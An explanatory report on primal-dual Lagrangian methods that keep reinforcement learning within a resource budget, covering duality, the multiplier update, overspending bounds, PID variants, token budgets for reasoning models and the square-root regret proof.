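# Primal-dual methods for keeping reinforcement learning within a resource budget, and their bounds on overspending

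## Resource budgets in reinforcement learning and how a price enforces them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many tasks people want to automate this way also use up a limited resource, such as a factory's carbon allowance, a robot's battery charge or an online service's computing budget. Primal-dual methods limit this use by putting a price on the resource. The price rises when the program overspends and falls when it underspends, and the program learns to maximise its reward minus the price of what it uses. The name comes from optimisation theory, where finding the best way to act is the primal problem and finding the right price is the dual.

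Researchers have proved that, under suitable conditions, the total overspend of such a method grows far more slowly than the time it runs. How reassuring this is depends on how the proof defines "overspend".

### Policies, values and a cap

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step, the program, or agent, observes the current state s of its environment and picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. An episode lasts H steps, after which the environment resets. The agent learns a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

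The value of a policy is the total reward it earns in an episode, on average:

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

Here E stands for the average over everything random, including the policy's own choices. A companion quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected reward from state s onward if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. Comparing Q across actions shows which ones the policy should choose more often. An agent that knew all the transition probabilities could calculate these values directly. Reinforcement learning estimates them from sampled transitions instead, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. (Some papers replace the episode with an endless process in which each later step counts for a little less, by a discount factor γ. The ideas below carry over.)

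Now let each action also have a cost c(s, a), say in tonnes of carbon, and let V_c(π) be the expected total cost of an episode. In a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, the agent's task is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b

where b is the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways to write down a safety limit and count this one among the most popular. Several papers write it the other way up, as a useful quantity that must stay above a threshold, which changes the signs and nothing else.

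An engineer could replace the constraint with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that choosing the penalty can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because there is no straightforward relation between its size and the resulting behaviour.

Suppose a power plant chooses its fuel once per episode. Burning dirty fuel earns 1 and emits 1, burning clean fuel earns 0 and emits 0, and expected emissions are capped at 0.3. (The numbers come from a test problem in Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, recast here as a choice of fuel.) Always burning clean fuel meets the cap but earns nothing, while always burning dirty fuel earns 1 but emits more than three times the cap. A policy that burns dirty fuel with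 probability p earns p and emits p on average, so the best policy within the cap has p = 0.3.

No deterministic policy does as well. In an unconstrained decision process with episodes of fixed length, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that this may not hold once there is a constraint.

A fixed penalty does not produce the right mix either. If the penalty is less than 1 per unit of emissions, dirty fuel is still the better choice and the plant burns it every time. If the penalty is more than 1, the plant never burns it. At exactly 1, the plant is indifferent, so it has no reason to settle on 30 per cent.

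### The right price

The starting point for a better method is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − b)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price per unit of the resource. Economists would call it a shadow price, since no money changes hands. The agent loses λ for every unit it spends above the budget and gains λ for every unit it saves.

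For each price λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never lower than the reward of the best policy within the budget, because the price term never reduces L for a policy within the budget. Every price therefore gives an upper limit on the reward achievable within the budget, and the best price, λ⋆, makes this limit as low as possible. For the plant, L = p − λ(p − 0.3). When λ is below 1, L is highest at p = 1, so D(λ) = 1 − 0.7λ. When λ is above 1, L is highest at p = 0, so D(λ) = 0.3λ. D is lowest where the two lines meet, at λ⋆ = 1, and its value there is 0.3, which equals the reward of the best policy within the cap.

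This agreement is called strong duality. In many constrained problems the lowest upper limit stays strictly above the true optimum. Paternain and colleagues proved that there is no such gap here, even though V_r is not a concave function of the action probabilities, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly inside the budget. Their proof describes a policy by how often it visits each pair of state and action. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are a blend of theirs, and it earns and spends the same blend of what they earn and spend. So with a budget halfway between two others, the agent can earn at least the average of what those two would allow. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and a standard result of convex analysis then rules out a gap.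 Neural networks only approximate the full range of policies, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss can be made small if the approximation is good.

Strong duality does not guarantee that an agent facing the right price will stay within the budget. At λ = 1, every value of p is equally good for the plant, including p = 1.

The requirement that some policy stay strictly inside the budget is the Slater condition. Formally, there must be a policy π₀ with V_c(π₀) ≤ b − ρ for some positive ρ, and the Slater margin is the largest such ρ, the distance by which the most frugal policy can undercut the budget. The margin limits how high the best price can be. At λ⋆ no policy can push L above the best reward within budget, V_r(π⋆), while π₀ reaches at least V_r(π₀) + λ⋆ρ. Rearranging gives

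λ⋆ ≤ (V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π₀)) / ρ

In the plant, always burning clean fuel leaves a margin of 0.3, and the formula gives 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, the true value. In general, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound is at most H/ρ. With 100 steps and a margin of 0.01, H/ρ is 10,000, so a budget that policies can only just meet may need a very high price. If no policy can meet the budget, no finite price is high enough. Many algorithms use the margin to set a ceiling on the price, which requires the designer to have some idea of ρ. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) sets the ceiling at twice the corresponding bound.

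### Raising and lowering the price

Nobody knows λ⋆ in advance, so the algorithm looks for it while the agent learns, by alternating two updates.

The policy update improves the policy using r − λc as the reward. Because expectation is linear, the value of this altered reward is V_r − λV_c, so the update can use ordinary reinforcement learning methods. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of a step size times Q(s, a), where Q is calculated for the altered reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This gradually shifts probability toward actions with higher Q-values at the current price λ.

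The price update then compares the policy's cost with the budget:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η (V_c(π_k) − b))

Here k counts episodes, and the step size η determines how far the price moves per unit of overspend. The formula is a gradient descent step on L. The max keeps the price from going negative, since a negative price would reward the plant for polluting.

Suppose the price starts at zero, η = 0.3, and the plant always chooses the best fuel at the current price, since the choice is simple. It burns dirty fuel for the first five episodes, overspending by 0.7 each time. Each overspend adds 0.21 to the price, which reaches 1.05. Clean fuel is now better, but one clean episode lowers the price by 0.09, to 0.96, and dirty fuel is better again. The price then keeps cycling without settling, and each cycle has ten episodes, three dirty and seven clean. The plant therefore reaches its 30 per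 cent share of dirty fuel by switching between two policies, neither of which is the right policy on its own.

Lu and colleagues ran a well-known primal-dual algorithm with gradual policy updates on the same problem for 1,000 iterations, and its policy oscillated too. The crude choice of fuel is therefore not the only reason for the oscillation.

### The ledger rule

The price also works as a record of past overspending. Since max(0, x) is never less than x, every update satisfies

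λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + η × (overspend in episode k)

Adding these up over K episodes, from a starting price of zero, gives what one can call the ledger rule:

total overspend ≤ λ_{K+1} / η

*On the Convergence Time of Dual Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Programs* (2015) uses the same short induction for a class of general optimisation problems, so the argument is not specific to reinforcement learning.

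The plant's price after six episodes was 0.96, so by the rule its total overspend is at most 0.96 / 0.3 = 3.2. The plant emitted five units against an allowance of 1.8, so its actual overspend is also 3.2. The two figures agree because the price never hit zero. When the max replaces a negative price with zero, some savings are no longer counted and the bound becomes loose.

Overspending thus depends on how high the price rises. If the price stays below some constant C, the total overspend is at most C/η, and a step size η proportional to 1/√K then gives the square-root bound these methods are known for. The ledger rule alone does not keep the price bounded. If no policy can meet the budget, the price and the overspend both grow without limit, even though the inequality still holds. The proofs therefore consist mostly of bounding the price, and this step requires the Slater margin.

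Under this rule, a small step size leads to more overspending. With η = 0.03, the plant would burn dirty fuel for its first 48 episodes before the price reached 1, and its overspend would settle at about 33 units instead of 3 or 4. However, a large η makes the price swing more widely around its best value.

Estimation error and price ceilings both complicate the rule in practice. The ledger records the cost figures used in the updates, but an agent that is still learning has only estimates of V_c. Its true overspend can therefore exceed the ledger by the accumulated estimation error, which a proof has to bound separately. If the price has a ceiling, further overspending can't raise it once it gets there. *Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Nonseparable Costs and Constraints* (2026) applies the ledger argument to a network of agents whose prices have a ceiling, and its key inequality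 is guaranteed only while the updates stay below that ceiling.

### Measuring lost reward and overspending

Three running totals describe how well a learning agent has done over K episodes. In each, π_k is the policy the agent used in episode k.

- Regret is the sum of V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_k), the reward lost compared with the best policy that respects the budget.
- Weak violation is the sum of V_c(π_k) − b, with savings in some episodes subtracted from excesses in others.
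- Strong violation is the sum of max(0, V_c(π_k) − b), so that savings offset nothing.

Theorems usually state that such a total is sublinear in K, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero, though the total may keep growing.

The ledger rule bounds only weak violation, so strong violation can keep growing, as it does at the plant. After 106 episodes the plant has burned dirty fuel 35 times, against an allowance of 31.8 units. Its weak violation is 3.2, the same as after six episodes, and will never exceed 4. Its strong violation is 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 and rises by another 2.1 every ten episodes for as long as the plant runs. Its regret is −3.2 because it earned more than the best policy within the cap by breaking the cap. A regret figure therefore means little without the violation figure.

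Sublinear strong violation guarantees sublinear weak violation. But weak violation can be zero while strong violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*.

### Four meanings of "within budget"

A claim that a system stays within its budget can mean at least four things.

Staying within budget can mean that one particular policy, usually the one that training produces, has an expected cost V_c(π) of at most b. This is the constraint in the CMDP.

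A budget can apply on average over episodes, so that the mean of V_c(π_k) across training is at most b, perhaps plus a small error. This mean is also the expected cost of a policy drawn at random from all those used in training, an identity that *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) relies on. If the training average is within budget, an operator can therefore meet the budget in expectation by drawing a policy this way. Lu and colleagues find this unsatisfactory for safety-critical uses. It requires storing every policy, and any single draw may far exceed the limit.

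It can mean in every episode: V_c(π_k) ≤ b for each k, so that strong violation is zero. Even this concerns expected cost.

Staying within budget can also mean that the costs the agent actually incurs never total more than b in any run. Only this last condition is a hard budget in the strict sense. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as stricter than the conventional limit on expected cost, and the difference is very large for the plant.

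| Within budget… | Dirty fuel with probability 0.3 in every episode | Price-driven plant, after the first six episodes |
|---|---|---|
| in expectation | yes | only if training happens to stop on a clean episode |
| on average over episodes | yes | yes, over each full cycle |
| in every episode | yes | no, over in 3 of every 10 |
| in the amount actually consumed per episode | no, over about 30% of the time | no, over in 3 of every 10 |

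The best policy for the CMDP breaks a hard cap of 0.3 every time it burns dirty fuel. If the budget is pooled over 100 episodes, the policy emits 30 units on average but still has about a 45 per cent chance of emitting more than 30. Only the policy of always burning clean fuel satisfies the hard cap in each episode, and it earns nothing.

Most theorems about primal-dual methods concern the budget in expectation or on average over episodes. Müller and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the regret bounds then known for these methods allowed errors to cancel across episodes, apart from those for a couple of recent algorithms that were too slow to be practical. Budgets are often called "hard constraints", which obscures the fact that the guarantees are about expectations or averages. For example, *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) uses "hard constraint violation" for what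 this report calls strong violation, a sum of expected excesses. Zhou and colleagues use "hard" the same way, but add that their guarantees do not imply safety in each episode during learning. Efroni and colleagues say their setting has no "real" concept of a budget, because the agent carries on learning however much it has overspent, whereas in other problems the process stops when the budget runs out.

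## Training under a cap: a simulated factory and robots in Safety Gym

The power plant example involved one decision and two fuels. A factory simulated by Rawat is complex enough that an agent has to learn, though a computer can still find the exact optimum.

The factory sells its goods for 10 a unit. Its state consists of its stock, from 0 to 8 units, and the level of demand, which switches at random between low and high. At each step the agent decides how many units to make, from 0 to 3, and which energy to use. Dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tons of CO₂ per unit produced, while clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. Each unit left in stock costs 1 per step. The process has no end, so Rawat discounts profits and emissions by 5 per cent per step, and all the totals below are discounted.

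The best policy without a cap earns 273.0 and emits about 104.5 tons. Rawat caps emissions at 30 per cent of that amount, or 31.35 tons.

Since reward and cost are weighted sums of a policy's visit frequencies, finding the best policy is a linear program. The factory has 18 states and 8 actions, which gives 144 unknowns, and a standard solver finds the exact solution, with a return of 186.4, emissions right at the cap, and a price λ⋆ of 1.20 per ton. Cutting emissions by 70 per cent costs slightly less than a third of the profit. The price matches the cost per ton of switching to clean energy, which adds 3 to the cost of a unit of production and avoids 2.5 tons.

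The learning agent instead uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects an entry after each observed transition. In the Lagrangian version, the agent learns from r − λc, where λ starts at zero and follows the update rule from the previous section. Rawat trained each version ten times, each time with a different random seed.

| | Return | Emissions (cap 31.35) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
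| Exact optimum | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Q-learning without a price | 257.8 ± 3.2 | 99.08 ± 2.62 | none |
| Q-learning with a learned price | 178.4 ± 4.0 | 28.44 ± 3.60 | 1.40 ± 0.00 |

The figures after ± are standard errors over the ten seeds. With a learned price, the agent's measured return is about 4 per cent below the optimum, partly because Rawat stops each evaluation after 100 steps, which removes 1 or 2 per cent of the return. The price rises smoothly and levels off, peaking within 1 per cent of its final value.

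### Did every run stay under the cap?

Average emissions are 2.91 tons below the cap, and Rawat counts the budget as met. But a standard error measures the uncertainty of the average. Single runs here vary √10 times as much, with a standard deviation of about 11.4 tons.

An average of 28.44 tons with a standard error of 3.60 is possible only if at least one of the ten runs exceeded the cap of 31.35 tons. If all ten had stayed within the cap, the standard error would have been largest with nine runs at exactly 31.35 tons and the tenth at 2.25, and even then it would have been only 2.91. If the runs roughly follow a bell curve, about four in ten were over the cap. Ten runs are also too few to show whether the method meets the cap on average, since a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean extends from about 20 to 37 tons.

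The carbon price in these runs was high enough to make clean energy the better choice. At 1.40 per ton, a unit costs 6.2 to make with dirty energy and 5.7 with clean energy, including the carbon price. The best policy therefore uses only clean energy, and it can't break the cap because even full production emits only 1.5 tons per step, or 30 tons in total. Any run over the cap must have used dirty energy even though clean energy was cheaper, presumably because its Q-values were still slightly wrong. A difference of 0.5 per unit is easy to miss when sales bring in 10. The final price was almost identical in all ten runs, so an operator watching only the price could not have told which runs were over the cap.

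### Robots among hazards

A table of Q-values cannot cover a walking robot's joint angles and sensor readings, which can take infinitely many values. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks. No solver can compute the exact optimum for these problems, so researchers compare methods with one another on shared test problems.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a widely used set of such problems. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which also proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard framework for safe exploration. A simulated robot has to reach a goal in an open arena. Each time it does, a new goal appears somewhere else, until 1,000 steps have passed. Hazards often lie on the direct route, and touching one incurs a cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot down. The simplest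 robot is a point that moves in a plane, and the most complex is Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joints.

Ray and colleagues also tested several algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which aims to keep every policy update close to the limit and needs considerably more computation. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with other types of robot, also ranks Lagrangian methods ahead of CPO on safety, although they did poorly on reward with robot arms.

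### Why the price reacts late

In most Safety Gym tasks, however, Stooke and colleagues found that primal-dual methods let costs overshoot the limit or swing around it for a long time. They traced this to the update rule, which sets the penalty weight to a running total of past overspending.

A simplified version of their argument treats training as continuous. Let x be the current overspend, and suppose that learning pushes costs up when the price is below λ⋆ and down when it is above, at a rate a:

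dx/dt = −a(λ − λ⋆)

The ordinary update is dλ/dt = ηx. Together they give

d²x/dt² = −aηx

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. Such a weight never comes to rest.

The multiplier starts too low, so costs exceed the limit, and every episode over the limit raises the multiplier. It peaks when costs return to the limit. By then it is far above λ⋆, so costs keep falling. Costs are now below the limit, so the multiplier falls too, but costs only start to rise again once it drops below λ⋆. When they reach the limit, the multiplier is at its lowest, and the next overshoot begins. The multiplier therefore trails costs by a quarter of a cycle, a lag that Stooke and colleagues found in their training curves. Real training usually has some damping, which depends on the curvature of the reward and cost functions, so the swings may eventually die down.

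A larger step size η makes the swings faster and smaller. In one Doggo task with a cost limit of 50, Stooke and colleagues raised the step size until the swings disappeared, but the robot then earned less reward. In a similar run on another task, the price jumped between extremes, so the robot was often learning only to avoid costs or only to collect reward, which may explain the loss.

Setting the multiplier λ to its best value at every step would not help either, because the Lagrangian is linear in λ for a fixed policy. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the minimising λ is therefore zero when the policy is under budget and the highest permitted value when it is over, even with perfect cost estimates. To fix this, the paper adds a quadratic term, which makes λ change continuously.

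### Proportional and derivative terms

Engineers call a controller that responds to accumulated error an integral controller, and they have long known that it tends to oscillate. The usual fix is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier:

Δ_k = V_c(π_k) − b

I_k = max(0, I_{k−1} + Δ_k)

λ_k = max(0, K_P Δ_k + K_I I_k + K_D max(0, V_c(π_k) − V_c(π_{k−1})))

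The constants K_P, K_I and K_D, called gains, set the strength of each term. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary update with step size K_I.

The proportional term responds to the current overspend, so the price jumps as soon as costs exceed the limit and drops as soon as they fall below it. In the spring equation, this adds friction:

d²x/dt² + aK_P dx/dt + aK_I x = 0

The derivative term raises the price while costs are rising, even if they are still under the limit. It acts like extra mass on the spring, slowing the rise in costs. The integral term is still needed because the other two fall to zero once costs are steady at the limit, leaving only the accumulated total to hold the price at λ⋆. This total also replaces the price in the ledger rule, so total overspend under PID control is at most I_K.

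Friction helps only if the policy responds gradually. The power plant, which switches fuels outright, would keep oscillating under any of these rules.

With K_I = 0.01 alone, Doggo's costs oscillated at each of four cost limits from 50 to 200. Setting K_P to 1 damped the oscillations, and at the limit of 200 adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Stooke and colleagues also estimated strong violation over all of training. In all four tasks they examined, with robots ranging from the point to Doggo, the proportional term reduced strong violation over a wide range of K_I. It made little difference only at K_I = 0.1 and above, where the integral term dominated.

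The researchers chose the gains for these results by hand, and the main comparisons used four runs per setting. The right gains also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies λ⋆ by 10, so the old gains become ten times too weak. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training then looked nearly the same when rewards were a tenth or ten times their original size.

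### Later tests of the update rules

*Saute RL* (2022) found less benefit from PID control, reporting no significant difference from the ordinary updates even after considerable tuning. It also shows that single episodes can far exceed the average cost. In a task where a simulated car drives to goals, the PID method had a mean cost of 13.72, but one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 83.

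Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger comparison on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later suite of the same kind. Four are navigation tasks, and in the other four a robot has to run as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit. The researchers first trained agents with the Lagrange multiplier fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier, the ordinary update and the PID update at two cost limits per task, with ten seeds each. The table shows some of the resulting costs, averaged over the last 5 per cent of training, with standard deviations.

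| Task | Limit | Best fixed price | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.91 ± 2.60 | 9.61 ± 2.43 | 4.10 ± 4.02 |
| Goal | 10 | 8.49 ± 4.84 | 9.06 ± 2.46 | 27.47 ± 2.13 |
| Goal | 25 | 25.48 ± 1.82 | 25.52 ± 0.56 | 30.84 ± 1.98 |
| Button | 25 | 14.11 ± 4.93 | 26.73 ± 2.30 | 24.85 ± 8.39 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.82 ± 2.95 | 22.26 ± 15.09 | 16.76 ± 28.28 |
| Ant | 400 | 506.27 ± 295.64 | 323.48 ± 162.65 | 376.74 ± 132.07 |

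The ordinary update kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, while the PID update and the fixed multiplier each did so in 9. The best method often changed with the limit, even within the same task, so Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits.

This does not refute the earlier findings. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with no derivative term and a proportional gain of 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, so even if the two programs scale costs differently, the proportional term was probably very weak in the newer test. The newer test also used a different measure, an average over the last 5 per cent of training, which leaves out the early overshoot that PID control is meant to prevent.

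The individual runs look much like those in the simulated factory. The ordinary update met the limit on average in twelve cases, but by the same calculation, at least one run in ten broke it in at least five of them. Spoor and colleagues suggest that practitioners might train with a stricter limit than they need.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) bases its update rule on a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this rule. Its tests so far are all in simulation.

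### Token budgets for language models

Since late 2025, researchers have used learned penalties to make language models write shorter answers. Reinforcement learning has made these models better at mathematics but also very wordy, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time.

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a budget B for the average length of an answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and after each batch of answers the usual update changes the multiplier on the length penalty by η (average length / B − 1). LACONIC caps the multiplier because, if it were very high, a short wrong answer would score better than a long correct one.

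The standard Lagrangian worked badly here. It penalizes an answer of length L by λ(L − B)/B, where B is the budget, so an answer under budget gets a bonus that grows as the answer gets shorter. One small model trained this way collapsed to answers of fewer than ten tokens, and its accuracy during training fell from 40 to 8 per cent before it recovered. Liu and colleagues therefore penalize only tokens above the budget, although the update to λ still counts unused tokens.

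This change takes the method outside the standard theory, so Liu and colleagues proved a separate bound on how much it can reduce accuracy. Assuming exact averages and a perfect policy update at every step, the loss is at most the budget B divided by the maximum answer length. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of about 4,000, the bound allows a loss of about 50 percentage points. Liu and colleagues call the bound conservative and often loose.

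The measured loss was far smaller. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with a budget of 2,000 tokens and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell from 51.1 to 50.3 per cent, and average length fell from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens. Changing the step size made little difference. At a budget of 1,500, values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 led to average lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. Fixed prices did worse than the learned price. At a budget of 1,000, the learned price gave 47.1 per cent accuracy with 1,643 tokens, while a fixed price of 0.01 gave 45.6 per cent with 2,897, and a fixed price of 0.05 gave 41.5 per cent with 1,528.

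In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) independently developed nearly the same method, including the one-sided penalty. In their main run, with a target of 4,000 tokens, the multiplier on the length penalty rose until about step 150 and was close to zero by step 450, while the average length fell from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target. This looks like the lag in the robot experiments, because the multiplier stayed positive long after the model had met its target. However, the answers did not grow longer again once the multiplier was near zero. Without the penalty, training favors longer answers only if they are more often correct.

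Both groups kept the average length near or below the target during training. On the mathematics tests, it was above the target every time:

| Study and model | Target in training | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,000 | 1,643 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 2,000 | 2,462 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 1,096 |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,000 | 5,873 |
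| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 12,000 | 14,428 |

The multiplier controls only the average over the training questions, and harder questions lead to longer answers. With the budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR averaged 1,556 on one of the four test sets and 3,976 on the hardest, a set of competition problems. Liu and colleagues also cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens in training but allowed 32,000 in the tests. Li and colleagues' smaller model, which exceeded its target in mathematics, averaged only 3,064 tokens on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. To get a certain average in use, an operator would have to train on a similar mix of questions or keep adjusting the multiplier after training.

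The constraint can apply to accuracy instead of length. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) looks for the shortest answers that keep accuracy above a chosen threshold, and its multiplier sets how heavily falling below that threshold is penalized.

### From training curves to guarantees

Experiments like these show how a method typically behaves with particular settings on particular problems, which is useful to an engineer with a similar problem. The overshoot would also have been hard to notice without them. But ten runs are too few to tell us much about rare failures. Even if all ten had stayed within the limit, the true share of runs that exceed it could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. More runs would narrow this range, but only for the same task, limit and settings, so a bound that covers untested problems has to come from a proof. Spoor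 and colleagues found that changing the limit alone could change which method did best.

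## The square-root bound: the optimistic primal-dual algorithm of 2020

In 2020, Efroni and colleagues published four algorithms for CMDPs in which the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards and costs. They proved that, for each algorithm, regret and overspending grow no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors. One of the four, OptPrimalDual-CMDP, uses the same two updates as the experiments above. It changes the policy gradually and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier according to the overspend. Several later proofs for primal-dual methods have the same structure as the proof for this algorithm.

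### One episode of the algorithm

The agent knows the number of states S, the number of actions A and the episode length H in advance. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step. This version maximises a reward under one budget, while Efroni and colleagues minimise a cost and allow several budgets. Each episode k has six stages.

1. Estimate the model. For each step, state and action, the agent knows the number of times n it has been there. It averages the rewards and costs it saw, and uses the share of visits that led to each next state as an estimate of that state's probability.
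2. Add bonuses. It raises each estimated reward and lowers each estimated cost by roughly H√(N/n), where N is the largest number of different states that can follow any one action.
3. Evaluate the current policy π_k with these adjusted figures, working backwards from the last step. This gives Q_r for the reward and Q_c for the resource. The agent cuts off impossible values, so a large bonus can't produce negative emissions.
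4. Improve the policy. The agent applies the exponential update from the first section, with step size t and Q = Q_r − λ_k Q_c. This is a form of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent suited to probabilities.
5. Adjust the price by η times the estimated overspend, keeping it between 0 and a ceiling C. This is projected gradient descent.
6. Run the episode with π_k and record what happened.

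The step sizes are η = C/(H√K) for the price and t = √(2 log A) / (H(1+C)√K) for the policy. An operator therefore has to choose the ceiling C and the number of episodes K before starting.

The bonuses implement optimism, which means acting on the most favourable estimates that the data allow. Without them, an agent might never retry an action that once gave a poor result by chance. Optimism is awkward for a resource budget because an action that the agent has never tried counts as highly rewarding and free of emissions. At the power plant, the price would stay at zero until the agent had burned enough dirty fuel to learn that the fuel pollutes.

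### Why the total grows like √K

The proof treats learning as a game between the policy and the dual variable, which sets the penalty for overspending. It bounds the loss from updating each one gradually, adds the error from wrong estimates, and then splits the total into separate bounds on regret and overspending.

**The price.** Let x_k be the estimated overspend in episode k, and compare the prices the algorithm used with any fixed price λ between 0 and C. Each update satisfies

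(λ_{k+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_k − λ)² + 2η x_k (λ_k − λ) + η² x_k²

This is an inequality because keeping the price between 0 and C can only move it closer to λ. The estimated overspend is never larger than H in either direction, and the price starts at zero. Adding up all K updates and rearranging gives

Σ (λ − λ_k) x_k ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηH²K/2 ≤ CH√K

The left side is the penalty that a fixed multiplier λ would have put on overspending, minus the penalty the algorithm applied. The first term on the right, λ²/(2η), is the loss from starting the multiplier at zero and raising it slowly. The second, ηH²K/2, is the loss from overreacting to single episodes. The chosen η makes these two terms equal when λ = C.

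**The policy.** Mirror descent has a similar guarantee. At any given state, its total loss compared with a fixed policy is at most (log A)/t + tM²K/2, where M = H(1+C) is the largest Q-value that can occur. With the chosen t, and added up over the H steps of an episode, the loss is at most

H²(1+C)√(2K log A)

This holds for every sequence of Q-values, even one designed to cause trouble, so a moving price does no harm.

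The proof must also compare the agent's policies with π⋆, the best policy within the budget, and this step needs optimism. The agent may have little data on the states that π⋆ would visit, so its estimates there may be far off. The bonuses ensure that, with high probability, the agent overestimates unfamiliar actions rather than underestimating them. The loss above then also bounds how far the true value of π⋆, at the prices used, can exceed the estimated value of the agent's own policies.

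**The estimates.** The agent's figures for its own policies are also wrong, but it collects data on exactly the states those policies visit. After n visits to a state and action, the error is of order 1/√n, and

1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n

At each step of the episode, SA pairs of state and action share K visits. The sum of their errors is largest when they share the visits equally, and it is then about 2√(SAK). There are H steps, and a wrong transition probability can distort everything the agent expects to collect afterwards, which adds a factor of about H√N. The total is of order

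E = H²√(SANK)

plus a term that does not grow with K except through logarithms.

**The sum.** Since π⋆ stays within the budget, charging it for overspending can't reduce its value. Combining the three bounds therefore gives, for every λ between 0 and C,

regret + λ × weak violation ≤ B

where B = H²(1+C)√(2K log A) + CH√K + (1+C)E, up to logarithmic factors. Every term is proportional to √K.

Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret. Setting λ = C would bound the violation if regret were never negative. But regret can be negative, as it was at the power plant, and a very negative regret would allow a very large violation.

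Strong duality rules this out. At the best price λ⋆, no policy has a higher priced value than V_r(π⋆). A policy that overspends by some amount can therefore earn at most λ⋆ times that amount more than π⋆, and over K episodes

regret ≥ −λ⋆ × weak violation

The power plant meets this limit exactly, with a regret of −3.2, a weak violation of 3.2 and λ⋆ = 1. Putting the two inequalities together gives

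(C − λ⋆) × weak violation ≤ B

Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, separate regret from violation in this way. Efroni and colleagues use a slightly longer argument that relies on a single policy whose visit frequencies are the average of those of all the policies used.

If the ceiling C is at least 2λ⋆, the weak violation is at most 2B/C. Nobody knows λ⋆ in advance, but it is at most H/ρ, where ρ is the Slater margin, so a ceiling of 2H/ρ is always high enough.

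### How high the ceiling must be

Efroni and colleagues also use the symbol ρ, but theirs is the upper bound on λ⋆ from the first section, calculated for some policy that stays strictly inside the budget. They use this bound as the ceiling C, so the factor 1 + 1/ρ in their violation bound is 1 + 1/C, not a penalty for a small Slater margin.

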